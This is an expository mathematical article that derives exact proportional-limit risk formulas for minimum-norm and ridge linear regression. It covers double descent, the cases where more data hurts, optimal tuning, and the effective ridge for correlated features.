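# Exact high-dimensional risk formulas for linear and random-feature regression

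## Regression with more parameters than data, and what an exact risk formula states

Linear regression predicts a number, the label, as a weighted sum of other quantities, the features. An analyst fits the weights to examples whose features and labels are both known. Textbook theory assumes far more examples than features, in which case the fitted weights are close to the true ones. Many modern models don't satisfy that assumption. Neural networks in particular often have more adjustable parameters than training examples, fit those examples perfectly, and still predict well on new ones.

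Linear regression with many features is about the simplest setting in which the same thing can happen, and it can be solved. When the number of features p and the number of samples n are both large and of comparable size, the fitted weights generally remain far from the true ones, but the prediction error approaches a definite value, which exact risk formulas give. Most proofs of these formulas use random matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries.

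### The model and two ways to fit it

Each of the n samples consists of a vector xᵢ of p features and a label

yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + εᵢ.

The features have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and β is the unknown vector of true coefficients. The noise εᵢ is independent of the features and has mean zero and variance σ². The rows of the n × p matrix X are the inputs, and the vector y contains the labels. The sample covariance is Σ̂ = XᵀX/n, and the overparameterisation ratio is γ = p/n.

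Ordinary least squares looks for the b that minimises ‖y − Xb‖². With p below n there is normally one answer. With p above n there are infinitely many, all of them fitting the data exactly, and the analyst needs some rule for choosing among them. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on the squared length of b:

β̂_λ = the b that minimises (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖², which equals (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

As λ falls to zero, the ridge estimator tends to β̂ = (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀy. The superscript ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix's nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero. When p > n, β̂ is the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest vector that fits the training data exactly. The same formula gives ordinary least squares when p < n.

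An example with one sample and two features, x = (1, 2) and y = 5, shows how ridge regression differs from the shortest exact fit. Any b with b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 fits exactly, for instance (5, 0), (3, 1) or (1, 2). Their squared lengths are 25, 10 and 5, and (1, 2) is the shortest of all exact fits. Ridge regression with λ = 5 gives (0.5, 1), which points in the same direction but predicts 2.5 instead of 5. As λ decreases to 0, the ridge solution keeps this direction and approaches (1, 2).

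Gradient descent started at zero finds the shortest least-squares coefficient vector, although few people who train large models set out to find it. As Hastie, Montanari and colleagues explain in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), each step from the current b adds a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xb). This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so b never leaves the space they span. If the step size is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, b converges to a least-squares solution, and only one such solution lies in that space. Every other solution adds a component perpendicular to all the training inputs, which makes b longer without changing any fitted value.

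The result depends on the starting point. In the example, a start at (2, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2), would end at (3, 1). Krogh and Hertz showed in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons* that, for a noiseless linear model with p above n, random initial weights with variance w₀² relative to the true ones multiply the final error by 1 + w₀².

### Excess risk, and its two parts

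The quantity of interest is the excess risk, or risk for short. For a new input x₀ it is

R_X(β̂) = E[(x₀ᵀβ̂ − x₀ᵀβ)² | X] = E[(β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β) | X].

This risk averages over the new input and the label noise but holds the training inputs X fixed, so it is still random and depends on which inputs were drawn. The expected squared error on a new label is higher by σ², which no predictor can remove. Dicker (2016), in *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension*, averages over X as well, while Dobriban and Wager, in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, set σ² = 1 and include it in the risk, so their values exceed the excess risk by one.

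Substituting y = Xβ + ε into the minimum-norm solution gives

β̂ − β = −Πβ + (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀε, with Π = I − Σ̂⁺Σ̂.

The matrix Π projects onto the directions perpendicular to every training input. Once X is fixed, the first term is fixed too, and the second averages to zero over the noise. The cross term therefore drops out of the expected square, and the risk is the sum of

bias βᵀΠΣΠβ and variance (σ²/n) Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ).

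The bias comes from the part of β in directions orthogonal to every training input. The minimum-norm solution has no component in those directions, and the matrix Σ in the middle of the expression weights the missing part by how much new inputs vary there. If p is below n and the inputs span the whole space, Π is zero and so is the bias.

Variance measures how much the fitted noise changes predictions. When Σ = I, the trace is the sum of 1/ŝ over the nonzero eigenvalues ŝ of Σ̂. A small ŝ means the training inputs hardly vary in some direction, so fitting noise there requires a large coefficient. New inputs have unit variance in that direction, so the large coefficient causes large prediction errors.

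In the two-feature example, suppose that Σ = I and the true coefficients are (3, 1). This vector is the sum of (1, 2), which the one sample determines, and (2, −1), about which the sample gives no information. The bias is the squared length of (2, −1), which is 5, compared with a null risk (the risk of always predicting zero) of 10. The variance is σ²/5.

For ridge regression with λ above zero, Cheng and Montanari (2024), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, write the same two parts as

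bias λ²βᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹β and variance (σ²/n) Tr(ΣΣ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻²).

With Σ = I, a direction with eigenvalue ŝ now contributes ŝ/(ŝ + λ)² to the trace instead of 1/ŝ. This contribution is at most 1/(4λ), however small ŝ is. But the penalty also shrinks the fit in every direction, which adds some bias even where the data are plentiful.

All of these expressions hold at any n and p, but they are of little direct use because each contains Σ̂, which changes from one training set to the next. Turning them into predictions requires knowing how Σ̂ relates to Σ, which depends on how p compares with n.

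### Why the sample covariance stays away from the true one

The oldest theory keeps p fixed while n grows. Σ̂ then converges to Σ, and the fitted coefficients follow a normal distribution around their limit. A second theory, from the 1990s and 2000s, allows p far above n but assumes that β is sparse, meaning that only a small number s of its entries are nonzero. The full Σ̂ is then a poor estimate of Σ, but its blocks on small groups of features are still accurate if n is well above s log p. The lasso, which penalizes the absolute sizes of the coefficients, takes advantage of this. For this reason, Cheng and Montanari regard the sparse regime as similar in many ways to the fixed-p one.

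In the proportional limit, p and n grow together with p/n tending to a fixed γ > 0, and β need not be sparse. Each entry of Σ̂ approaches the corresponding entry of Σ, but the matrix as a whole does not approach Σ. To see roughly why, take Gaussian features with Σ = I. Each of the p² entries of Σ̂ has an error of about 1/√n, so the squared errors sum to about p²/n. This sum equals the sum of the squared distances of the p eigenvalues of Σ̂ from 1, so the average squared distance is about p/n. That average goes to zero as n grows with p fixed, but stays near γ in the proportional limit.

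Marchenko and Pastur found the exact limiting distribution of these eigenvalues in 1967. For Σ = I, the nonzero ones spread over the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)². At γ = 1/2, with two samples per feature, the interval runs from 0.09 to 2.91, although every true eigenvalue is 1. The mismatch is worse when p exceeds n, because Σ̂ has rank at most n and so at least p − n of its eigenvalues are exactly zero. Using a different estimate of Σ may not help either, since, as Dicker points out, an estimator that is accurate in all directions at once may not exist in this regime.

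Dicker also considers the cases outside the proportional limit, assuming that the features are uncorrelated Gaussians and the analyst knows only the length of β. He shows that the behaviour is standard when p/n tends to zero, but that when p/n tends to infinity, no method does better in the worst case than predicting zero.

### What "exact" means here

The eigenvalues of Σ̂ are spread out, but for large n and p their histogram is nearly the same for every training set. The traces in the variance formula are averages over that histogram, so they also vary little, and a similar argument applies to the bias. Physicists call such quantities self-averaging. A typical theorem states that as n and p grow with p/n → γ, the random risk R_X converges with probability one to a number that depends only on γ, λ, σ², the eigenvalues of Σ, and how β aligns with the eigenvectors of Σ.

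An exact risk formula gives the limiting risk, including its constants. For least squares with p below n, the limit is σ²γ/(1 − γ) for any Σ and β, while fixed-p theory gives the approximation σ²p/n. With n = 1000, the two compare as follows.

| Features p | Fixed-p approximation | Proportional limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05σ² | 0.053σ² |
| 500 | 0.5σ² | σ² |
| 900 | 0.9σ² | 9σ² |

The first row is relevant to a question that Cheng and Montanari raise. Nothing in a single data set, say with n = 1000 and p = 50, determines whether p is "fixed" or "proportional to n". They argue that the division into regimes reflects proof techniques more than any statistical fact. In this example, the proportional formula works where the older one does, and it also works where the older one fails badly. A finite-sample bound, which limits the risk at a given n, often includes an unspecified constant factor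 and could not distinguish between the two columns.

In practice, the formulas are accurate at smaller n than the proved guarantees suggest. Hastie and colleagues show that for the minimum-norm interpolator the bias and variance lie within a constant times n^(−1/7) of their predicted values, with high probability, as long as p/n stays away from 1. At n = 1000, n^(−1/7) is still 0.37. They expect the true order to be n^(−1/2), which is about 0.03 at that n, and prove that order for ridge regression. Sollich, in *Learning in large linear perceptrons and why the thermodynamic limit is relevant*, computed the first correction to the average error for uncorrelated Gaussian inputs. If p/n is below about 0.58 or above 1.25, the infinite-size formula is a good approximation once p is well above 5, so a few tens of features are enough. Dobriban and Wager compared their ridge formula with simulations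 at n = 20, using strongly unequal eigenvalues, and also found it accurate.

The limiting risk describes typical training sets, but the risk on an atypical one can be much higher. Any method that fits noisy labels exactly must satisfy X(β̂ − β) = ε, and if the training inputs are nearly linearly dependent, every solution β̂ − β has a large norm. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) uses this to prove lower bounds on the probability of a very large risk. The bounds apply to every exact linear interpolator, both at fixed n and p and in the proportional limit.

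### How the formulas came about

Marchenko and Pastur's 1967 result concerned eigenvalues. Physicists connected it to prediction around 1990, when they studied linear regression as the linear perceptron, a one-layer network trained to imitate a "teacher" with known weights. Hertz, Krogh and Thorbergsson solved the model in 1989. Opper solved it separately that year by the replica method, a way of averaging over random data that physicists had developed for disordered materials. Krogh and Hertz found that without noise the remaining error is a fraction 1 − n/p of the null risk, which is the bias that Hastie and colleagues later proved for a much wider class of features. Krogh and Hertz's *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise* (1992) treated noisy examples more fully.

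Statisticians reached the same results independently. In 2016, Dicker gave a closed formula for the risk of optimally tuned ridge regression with uncorrelated Gaussian features, and in 2018 Dobriban and Wager extended the theory to general Σ with random coefficients. Advani and Saxe used the uncorrelated model in 2017 to reproduce several effects seen in the training of neural networks.

Double descent, a risk curve that peaks at p = n and then falls again, brought the subject a large audience. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal reported it for neural networks and random forests in 2019. Hastie and colleagues derived such curves for linear regression the same year, and Mei and Montanari did so for features from a random network. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), Loog, Viering and colleagues traced the curve back to simulations by Vallet and colleagues in 1989, a first theoretical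 treatment by Opper and colleagues in 1990, and plots on real data by Duin in 2000.

Later work has mostly extended the formulas to more general conditions. In 2020, Wu and Xu, and Richards and colleagues, covered coefficient vectors aligned with Σ. Cheng and Montanari removed the requirement that p be proportional to n, allowed infinitely many features, and made the error multiplicative, so the formula remains informative when the risk tends to zero. Montanari's 2025 lectures, *Overparametrized models*, present several earlier theorems as special cases of that result. The formulas are now also used in other arguments. For example, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses the ridgeless formula to compute the risk of its first training stage.

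## Uncorrelated features: deriving the risk formula and its peak at p = n

When the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so that Σ = I, the risk is the squared distance ‖β̂ − β‖² averaged over the label noise. Its limit depends on β only through the squared length r² = ‖β‖². Most of the numerical examples below use r² = 5 and σ² = 1, so the SNR and the null risk are both 5.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

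The variance of the minimum-norm solution is σ²/n times the sum of 1/ŝ over the nonzero eigenvalues ŝ of Σ̂, so small eigenvalues matter most. Suppose that the entries of X are independent with mean zero and variance 1. As n and p grow with p/n → γ, the histogram of the eigenvalues approaches the density

f(s) = √((s₊ − s)(s − s₋)) / (2πγs), for s between s₋ = (1 − √γ)² and s₊ = (1 + √γ)².

This is the Marchenko–Pastur law. For γ < 1 it describes all the eigenvalues. For γ > 1 it describes a fraction 1/γ of them, and the rest are exactly zero.

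The average eigenvalue is 1 at every γ, but the lower edge s₋ falls to 0.0026 at γ = 0.9 and reaches zero at γ = 1. Above γ = 1, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue rises again, to 0.0024 at γ = 1.1, 0.17 at γ = 2 and 1 at γ = 4. At γ = 1, about 6% of the eigenvalues lie below 0.01, and the density near zero grows like 1/(π√s), so the average of 1/s is infinite.

*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a simple example of how the small eigenvalues arise. Take p − 1 samples that point along the first p − 1 coordinate axes, each with the typical length √p. The nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX then all equal p. Add one more Gaussian sample. Nearly all of its squared length lies in the span of the old samples, and only one coordinate g, of typical size 1, lies outside it. The new sample is therefore almost a linear combination of the old ones, and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue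 drops from p to at most about g²/2. When n is far below p, a new sample lies mostly outside the span of the others, so this doesn't happen.

### The Stieltjes transform and the variance

The average of 1/ŝ is easiest to find from the Stieltjes transform m(z) = (1/p)Tr(Σ̂ − zI)⁻¹, which is the average of 1/(ŝ − z) over all p eigenvalues ŝ of Σ̂. At z = −λ, it is the average of 1/(ŝ + λ), so the same function also works for ridge regression.

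A short argument gives an equation for it. Let A = Σ̂ + λI. Since A⁻¹A = I, taking traces gives

p = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ + λpm(−λ).

Each sample xᵢ in the sum also appears inside A, which makes the term awkward. Removing it from A, with the standard formula for the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change, turns xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ/n into q/(1 + q). Here q = xᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹xᵢ/n, and A₋ᵢ is the matrix A without sample i. Now xᵢ and A₋ᵢ are independent, so for large p the value of q is close to Tr(A⁻¹)/n, which is γm. Substituting this and dividing by p leaves

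m/(1 + γm) + λm = 1.

This is a quadratic equation in m, and its positive solution is

m(−λ) = [−(1 − γ + λ) + √((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ)] / (2γλ).

For γ < 1, setting λ = 0 in the equation gives m = 1/(1 − γ), so the average of 1/ŝ is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.9. Multiplying m by σ²p/n gives the variance, σ²γ/(1 − γ).

For γ > 1, the zero eigenvalues make m infinite at λ = 0, but they contribute nothing to the variance. The easiest way to exclude them is to exchange the roles of samples and features. XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and XXᵀ/p is the sample covariance of a data set with p samples and n features, whose feature-to-sample ratio 1/γ is below 1. The result for γ < 1 therefore applies with 1/γ in place of γ, and the variance is σ²(1/γ)/(1 − 1/γ) = σ²/(γ − 1).

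### The bias, by rotation

There is bias only above the threshold, where it equals βᵀΠβ when Σ = I. Hastie and colleagues use symmetry to find its expected value. Rotating Gaussian features doesn't change the distribution of X, so the expected bias is the same for every β of length r. Averaging the bias over β placed along each of the p coordinate axes gives r²Tr(Π)/p. Since Π projects onto p − n dimensions, its trace is p − n, and the expected bias is r²(1 − n/p), or r²(1 − 1/γ).

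The theorem of Hastie and colleagues does not need Gaussian features. It assumes independent entries with mean zero, variance 1 and a finite moment of some order above 4, and concludes that with probability one

- for γ < 1, the risk tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ);
- for γ > 1, it tends to r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1).

Newer work still often starts from this formula. For example, *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) re-proves the Gaussian case, separately for γ < 1 and γ > 1, before moving to more general features.

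### The shape of the curve

With r² = 5 and σ² = 1 the formula gives these values.

| γ | Bias | Variance | Risk | Squared length of β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 14.55 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.24 | 3.47 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.33 | 4.08 | 1.58 |

The risk rises to infinity at γ = 1, falls to a local minimum of about 3.47 at γ ≈ 1.81, and then rises slowly towards 5. It is below the null risk only when γ is less than 5/6 or greater than 5/4. Between those values, always predicting zero would give a lower risk than fitting the data.

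Below the threshold, the least-squares risk is lower than the null risk when γ < SNR/(SNR + 1). Above the threshold, if SNR > 1, the risk of the minimum-norm solution is lower than the null risk when γ > SNR/(SNR − 1). It has a local minimum of σ²(2√SNR − 1) at γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1). If SNR ≤ 1, the risk above the threshold decreases as γ grows but never drops below the null risk. For example, when r² = σ² = 1, it equals 1 + 1/(γ(γ − 1)).

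In this model, the risk never falls as low in the second descent as it does at small γ, so the lowest risk always occurs with fewer parameters than samples. One reason is that adding parameters also makes the problem harder. Loureiro (2025) observes in *Mathematics of Deep Learning* that each new parameter comes with a new input dimension, so the number of samples per unknown coefficient falls. In a neural network, one can add parameters by widening a layer while the inputs stay the same. For the global minimum to lie beyond the threshold, the model needs correlated features or misspecification, meaning that the fit omits some relevant features.

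### Why the variance falls beyond the threshold

With Σ = I, adding parameters to a model that already fits the noise perfectly reduces the variance. The variance here is the expected squared length of the shortest vector b that solves Xb = ε. Adding columns to X can't make this vector longer, because the old solution, padded with zeros, still solves the new equations. Usually a shorter solution becomes available, since the fit can spread the same noise over more coefficients.

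In the simplest case, there is one sample whose features all equal 1 and whose noise is ε. To fit this noise with one feature, the coefficient has to be ε. With p features, each coefficient can be ε/p, so the coefficient vector has squared length ε²/p. For a new input with independent features of variance 1, the resulting error has variance ε²/p instead of ε².

Hastie and colleagues also give the limiting squared length of the whole solution β̂, shown in the last column of the table. Above the threshold it is r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1). Both terms shrink as γ grows, but the shrinkage of the first isn't helpful, because it happens as the fit recovers less of the true β, which also raises the bias.

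### More data can hurt

Varying p changes the true coefficient vector as well as the model, which makes the risk curve harder to interpret. Varying n with p fixed avoids this because the true coefficients, features and noise level stay the same. Nakkiran varied n in the formula to show that extra samples can make the minimum-norm solution worse.

With p = 200 and n = 100, the bias is 2.5 and the variance is 1, so the risk is 3.5. Adding 80 samples (n = 180) lowers the bias to 0.5 but raises the variance to 9, so the risk rises to 9.5.

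For n below p, each new sample reduces the bias by r²/p = 0.025. It also adds a noisy label, which the solution fits mainly by using the part of the new input that lies outside the span of the earlier ones. The squared length of this part is about p − n, which is 100 at n = 100 but only 20 at n = 180. Nakkiran derives an exact expression for the increase in Tr(XXᵀ)⁻¹ caused by one sample, with this squared length in the denominator. For large p, a new sample adds roughly σ²p/(p − n)² to the variance, or 0.02 at n = 100 and 0.5 at n = 180. The two effects balance at n ≈ 111, where the risk is lowest for n below p. The risk peaks at n = 200 and then falls, but it doesn't drop below its value at n = 111 until n is about 258. An analyst who has 180 samples and uses the minimum-norm solution would therefore get a lower risk by discarding 69 of them.

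Nakkiran's simulation used p = 1000, r² = 1 and σ = 0.1. With so little noise, the risk starts rising later. According to the formula, it falls to 0.19 at n = 900, then climbs back to the null risk of 1 by n = 990. The average over 50 simulated data sets agreed closely with the theory. His bias and variance differ from the ones above because he averages over the training inputs as well as the noise. In the example with n = 100 and p = 200, his bias is 1.25 and his variance is 2.25, which give the same total of 3.5.

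These results describe limits or averages, so the risks on two particular training sets could be in the opposite order. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) addresses this by proving central limit theorems for the risk, which give confidence intervals at each sample size. Where the interval for the larger sample lies wholly above the interval for the smaller one, the increase in risk is unlikely to be due to chance.

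### Exact averages at finite n

For Gaussian features, one can compute the expected risk at any n and p with no limit at all. Breiman and Freedman did so for p ≤ n in 1983, and Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, added the case p > n. With all the relevant features in the model, the expected excess risk is

- σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2;
- infinite for p = n − 1, n and n + 1;
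- r²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2.

The bias is the same as before, so only the variance remains to be derived. It is σ² times the expected trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The reciprocal of the i-th diagonal entry of this matrix is the squared distance from sample i to the space spanned by the other n − 1 samples. There are p − n + 1 directions perpendicular to that space, and the sample has an independent standard normal component in each, so the squared distance has a χ² distribution with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a χ² variable with k degrees of freedom has mean 1/(k − 2) when k > 2, and infinite mean otherwise. The expected trace is therefore n/(p − n − 1) when p > n + 1, and infinite at p = n and p = n + 1. For p < n, the same argument works with features in place of samples.

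At p = n the average risk is infinite, but the risk is finite on almost every training set. The squared distance has one degree of freedom, so with probability about 0.8% it falls below 0.0001 and its reciprocal exceeds 10,000. The average diverges because of rare cases like this and still more extreme ones.

At n = 200 and p = 400, the exact average is 3.505 and the limiting value is 3.5. The agreement worsens near the threshold. With n still 200, the exact average is 10.98 and the limit 10.45 at p = 220, but at p = 202 the exact average is 200 and the limit 100. Far from the threshold, the limit is close even for small n and p. At n = 10 and p = 20, with the same p/n as the first example, the exact average is 3.61. Belkin and colleagues also prove that, when p/n stays away from 1, the probability that the error on a single training set is not close to its predicted value falls exponentially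 as n and p grow.

Formulas this explicit usually depend on the Gaussian distribution, but there are exceptions. Belkin and colleagues studied a noise-free model whose features are randomly chosen Fourier waves, and *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) derives finite-size and limiting formulas for a version with noise.

### Ridge regression removes the peak

The peak comes from dividing by small eigenvalues, and a ridge penalty prevents that. With Σ = I, a direction in which Σ̂ has eigenvalue ŝ adds on average

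(r²/p) λ²/(ŝ + λ)² + (σ²/n) ŝ/(ŝ + λ)²

to the risk, the first term being bias and the second variance. Summing over the eigenvalues gives the limiting ridge risk,

R(λ) = r²λ²m′(−λ) + σ²γ[m(−λ) − λm′(−λ)],

where m′(−λ), the derivative of m, is the average of 1/(ŝ + λ)².

To find the best λ, differentiate the contribution of a single direction. The derivative is 2ŝ/(ŝ + λ)³ times (r²λ/p − σ²/n), so it changes sign at

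λ* = σ²γ/r²

whatever the value of ŝ. The same penalty is best for every direction at once, including the ones with tiny eigenvalues, and so there is no need to know the eigenvalue distribution to choose it. At λ* each contribution simplifies to (σ²/n)/(ŝ + λ*), and the risk to σ²γm(−λ*).

Dobriban and Wager write the optimal risk in closed form. As an excess risk with general σ², it is

R* = ½[a + √(a² + 4r²σ²)], with a = r²(1 − 1/γ) − σ².

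The tuned risk R* depends on γ only through a. Since a increases with γ and R* increases with a, the tuned risk rises smoothly from zero towards the null risk as γ grows, with no peak.

| γ | Best penalty λ* | Tuned ridge risk | Minimum-norm risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.59 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.79 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.22 | 1.98 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.11 | 3.5 |
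| 4 | 0.8 | 4.00 | 4.08 |

Tuning matters a great deal near the threshold and very little at γ = 4. In the example with p = 200, the analyst with 180 samples no longer has any reason to discard data.

A penalty that is too small lowers the peak without removing it. With λ fixed at 0.01, the risk is 0.93 at γ = 0.5, 4.77 at γ = 1 and 3.46 at γ = 2. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) also illustrates, for both ridge regression and the lasso, that the risk at the best penalty rises steadily with p/n, while the risk at a fixed penalty may go up and down.

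Even after tuning, the way risk grows with the signal changes at p = n. Dobriban and Wager held the noise fixed and let the signal strength r grow. The tuned risk levels off at the least-squares value for γ < 1, grows in proportion to r for γ = 1, and grows in proportion to r² for γ > 1. With r² = 500 and σ² = 1, the risk is about 1 at γ = 0.5, 22 at γ = 1 and 251 at γ = 2. When there are fewer samples than parameters, no choice of λ can recover the part of β orthogonal to every sample.

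Many methods, including gradient descent stopped early, are spectral filters, which multiply the least-squares fit along each eigenvector of Σ̂ by a factor f that depends on the eigenvalue ŝ. With Σ = I, the best f minimises (r²/p)(1 − f)² + (σ²/n)f²/ŝ. The solution is ŝ/(ŝ + λ*), the factor that tuned ridge regression applies, so early stopping can at best match ridge here. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) finds necessary and sufficient conditions for tuned ridge to be the best continuous spectral filter, and some kinds of correlated features also satisfy them.

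The formula for λ* contains r² and σ², which an analyst doesn't normally know. Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training label from a fit to all the others, gives the same asymptotic risk as using λ*.

### Does tuning always make more data helpful?

The closed form shows that the tuned risk falls with n in the proportional limit. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved a stronger statement for uncorrelated Gaussian features. They showed that adding one sample never increases the expected risk of ridge regression with the best penalty, whatever the values of n, p, σ and β.

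The proof is short. Written in terms of the eigenvalues t₁, …, t_p of XᵀX, the expected risk at the best penalty is the average of

Σᵢ σ²/(tᵢ + pσ²/r²).

A new sample x adds the matrix xxᵀ to XᵀX, which cannot lower any eigenvalue, so no term of the sum can grow. The constant pσ²/r² is nλ*, so in the convention without the factor 1/n the best penalty is the same at every sample size. Nakkiran and colleagues show that with any larger constant penalty, the risk also never rises with n. They prove a similar result for model size, where the model sees a random projection of the input. Under the best penalty, adding dimensions to the projection never raises the risk.

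They also tested the idea on five-layer convolutional networks trained to classify CIFAR-100 images. The networks showed double descent as their width grew. Choosing the best penalty for each width largely removed it, but no single penalty was best for all widths.

Even with the best penalty, more samples can increase the risk. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a counterexample with two features. With probability 0.98 the input is (1, 0) and the label is exactly 1. Otherwise the input is (0, 1) and the label is +20 or −20 at random. The best predictor is linear, yet the excess risk at the best penalty rises from just under 0.157 with one sample to above 0.179 with two. The same penalty applies to both directions, but the noiseless one needs almost no penalty and the very noisy one needs a large penalty. A second sample makes the noisy direction more likely to appear in the data. The noise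 in this example depends on the input, which the standard model excludes.

For correlated Gaussian features with ordinary noise, Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that the tuned risk still never rises with n, and they checked a sufficient condition numerically in many cases. Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved the claim in the proportional limit for general covariances. Their proof does not assume that the labels follow a linear model, but it does require the strength of the linear signal relative to the rest to stay fixed. They showed that ridge regression is asymptotically equivalent to averaging minimum-norm fits over many random subsamples of the data, with smaller subsamples corresponding to larger penalties. At the best subsample size, the risk of this average cannot rise as the data grow, so the risk of tuned ridge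 cannot rise either. This result does not prove the original conjecture, which concerns every finite n.

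## Correlated features: the effective ridge and the general risk formula

Most real features are correlated and differ in variance. To model this, let xᵢ = Σ^{1/2}zᵢ, where the entries of zᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance 1, and Σ is a covariance matrix with positive eigenvalues s₁, …, s_p and eigenvectors v₁, …, v_p. New inputs have variance sⱼ along vⱼ, so an error in the coefficient along vⱼ increases the risk more when sⱼ is large. But the training inputs also vary more there, which makes the coefficient easier to estimate. The risk therefore depends on the direction of β as well as its length.

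The expressions for the bias and variance of ridge regression still apply. When Σ = I, the eigenvalues of Σ̂ were enough to evaluate them, but now the expressions also involve Σ, whose eigenvectors generally differ from those of Σ̂. Dobriban and Wager say the main mathematical difficulty in their work is finding the limits of traces that contain both matrices.

### Deterministic equivalents

A deterministic equivalent of a large random matrix Q is a fixed matrix D that gives nearly the same values in traces and quadratic forms. More precisely, (1/p)Tr(BQ) − (1/p)Tr(BD) and uᵀQw − uᵀDw both tend to zero as n and p grow, for any fixed matrix B of bounded norm and any fixed vectors u and w of bounded length. The notation for this is Q ≃ D. For ridge regression the basic equivalence is

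λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ ≃ κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹,

where the effective ridge κ is a number larger than λ.

Without label noise, ridge regression misses the part λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹β of the true coefficient vector β. By the equivalence, it misses on average a fraction κ/(sⱼ + κ) of the coefficient along vⱼ. Ridge regression with penalty κ would miss the same fraction if it used Σ in place of Σ̂.

The two matrices do not become close. With Σ = I, γ = 1/2 and λ = 0.1, the effective ridge is 0.174 and the matrix on the right is 0.148 times the identity. The eigenvalues of the matrix on the left average 0.148 but range from about 0.03 to 0.54. Because of this spread, one can't square both sides. The average squared eigenvalue on the left is 0.035, whereas 0.148² is 0.022. The bias contains a product of two such matrices, so its limit needs a correction factor, which becomes very large near the interpolation threshold.

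### Finding κ by leaving out one sample

Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, derives the equation for κ by separating each sample from the others. With A = Σ̂ + λI, and A₋ᵢ again denoting A without sample i, the rank-one formula from the uncorrelated case (the Sherman–Morrison formula) yields

xᵢᵀA⁻¹ = xᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹/(1 + qᵢ), with qᵢ = xᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹xᵢ/n.

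The qᵢ are nearly the same for every sample. Since xᵢ = Σ^{1/2}zᵢ, we have qᵢ = zᵢᵀMzᵢ/n, where M = Σ^{1/2}A₋ᵢ⁻¹Σ^{1/2} is independent of zᵢ. The mean of zᵢᵀMzᵢ is Tr(M). For Gaussian zᵢ, its variance is 2Tr(M²), which is of order p, so qᵢ typically differs from Tr(M)/n by about 1/√n. The Hanson–Wright inequality gives similar control for many non-Gaussian features. Removing one sample hardly changes the trace, so every qᵢ is close to q = Tr(ΣA⁻¹)/n.

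Now write Σ̂A⁻¹ as an average over samples:

Σ̂A⁻¹ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀA⁻¹ ≃ (1/(1 + q)) (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹.

In each term xᵢ is independent of A₋ᵢ, so inside a trace one can replace xᵢxᵢᵀ with its mean Σ. This gives Σ̂A⁻¹ ≃ ΣA⁻¹/(1 + q). But Σ̂A⁻¹ + λA⁻¹ = I, and therefore

A⁻¹ ≃ (Σ/(1 + q) + λI)⁻¹.

Multiplying by λ and setting κ = λ(1 + q) gives the equivalence stated above.

It remains to find q. Inserting the equivalent of A⁻¹ into q = Tr(ΣA⁻¹)/n gives q = (1 + q)df1(κ)/n, where df1(κ) = Tr Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹ is the sum of sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ) over all directions. Hence 1/(1 + q) = 1 − df1(κ)/n, and

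λ = κ(1 − df1(κ)/n).

For each λ > 0 this equation has exactly one positive solution κ, which is easy to find by bisection. When Σ = I, the equation is quadratic. At λ = 0.01 its positive solution is 0.020 for γ = 0.5, 0.105 for γ = 1 and 1.020 for γ = 2, so the same small penalty has very different effects below, at and above the threshold.

### What κ measures

The ratio κ/λ equals 1 + q, and an analyst can observe it directly. Hastie and colleagues use a shortcut for leave-one-out cross-validation in which the error on a held-out sample equals its training residual divided by 1 − xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ/n. This divisor equals 1/(1 + qᵢ), so held-out errors are about κ/λ times the training residuals. With γ = 2 and λ = 0.01, the ratio is about 102.

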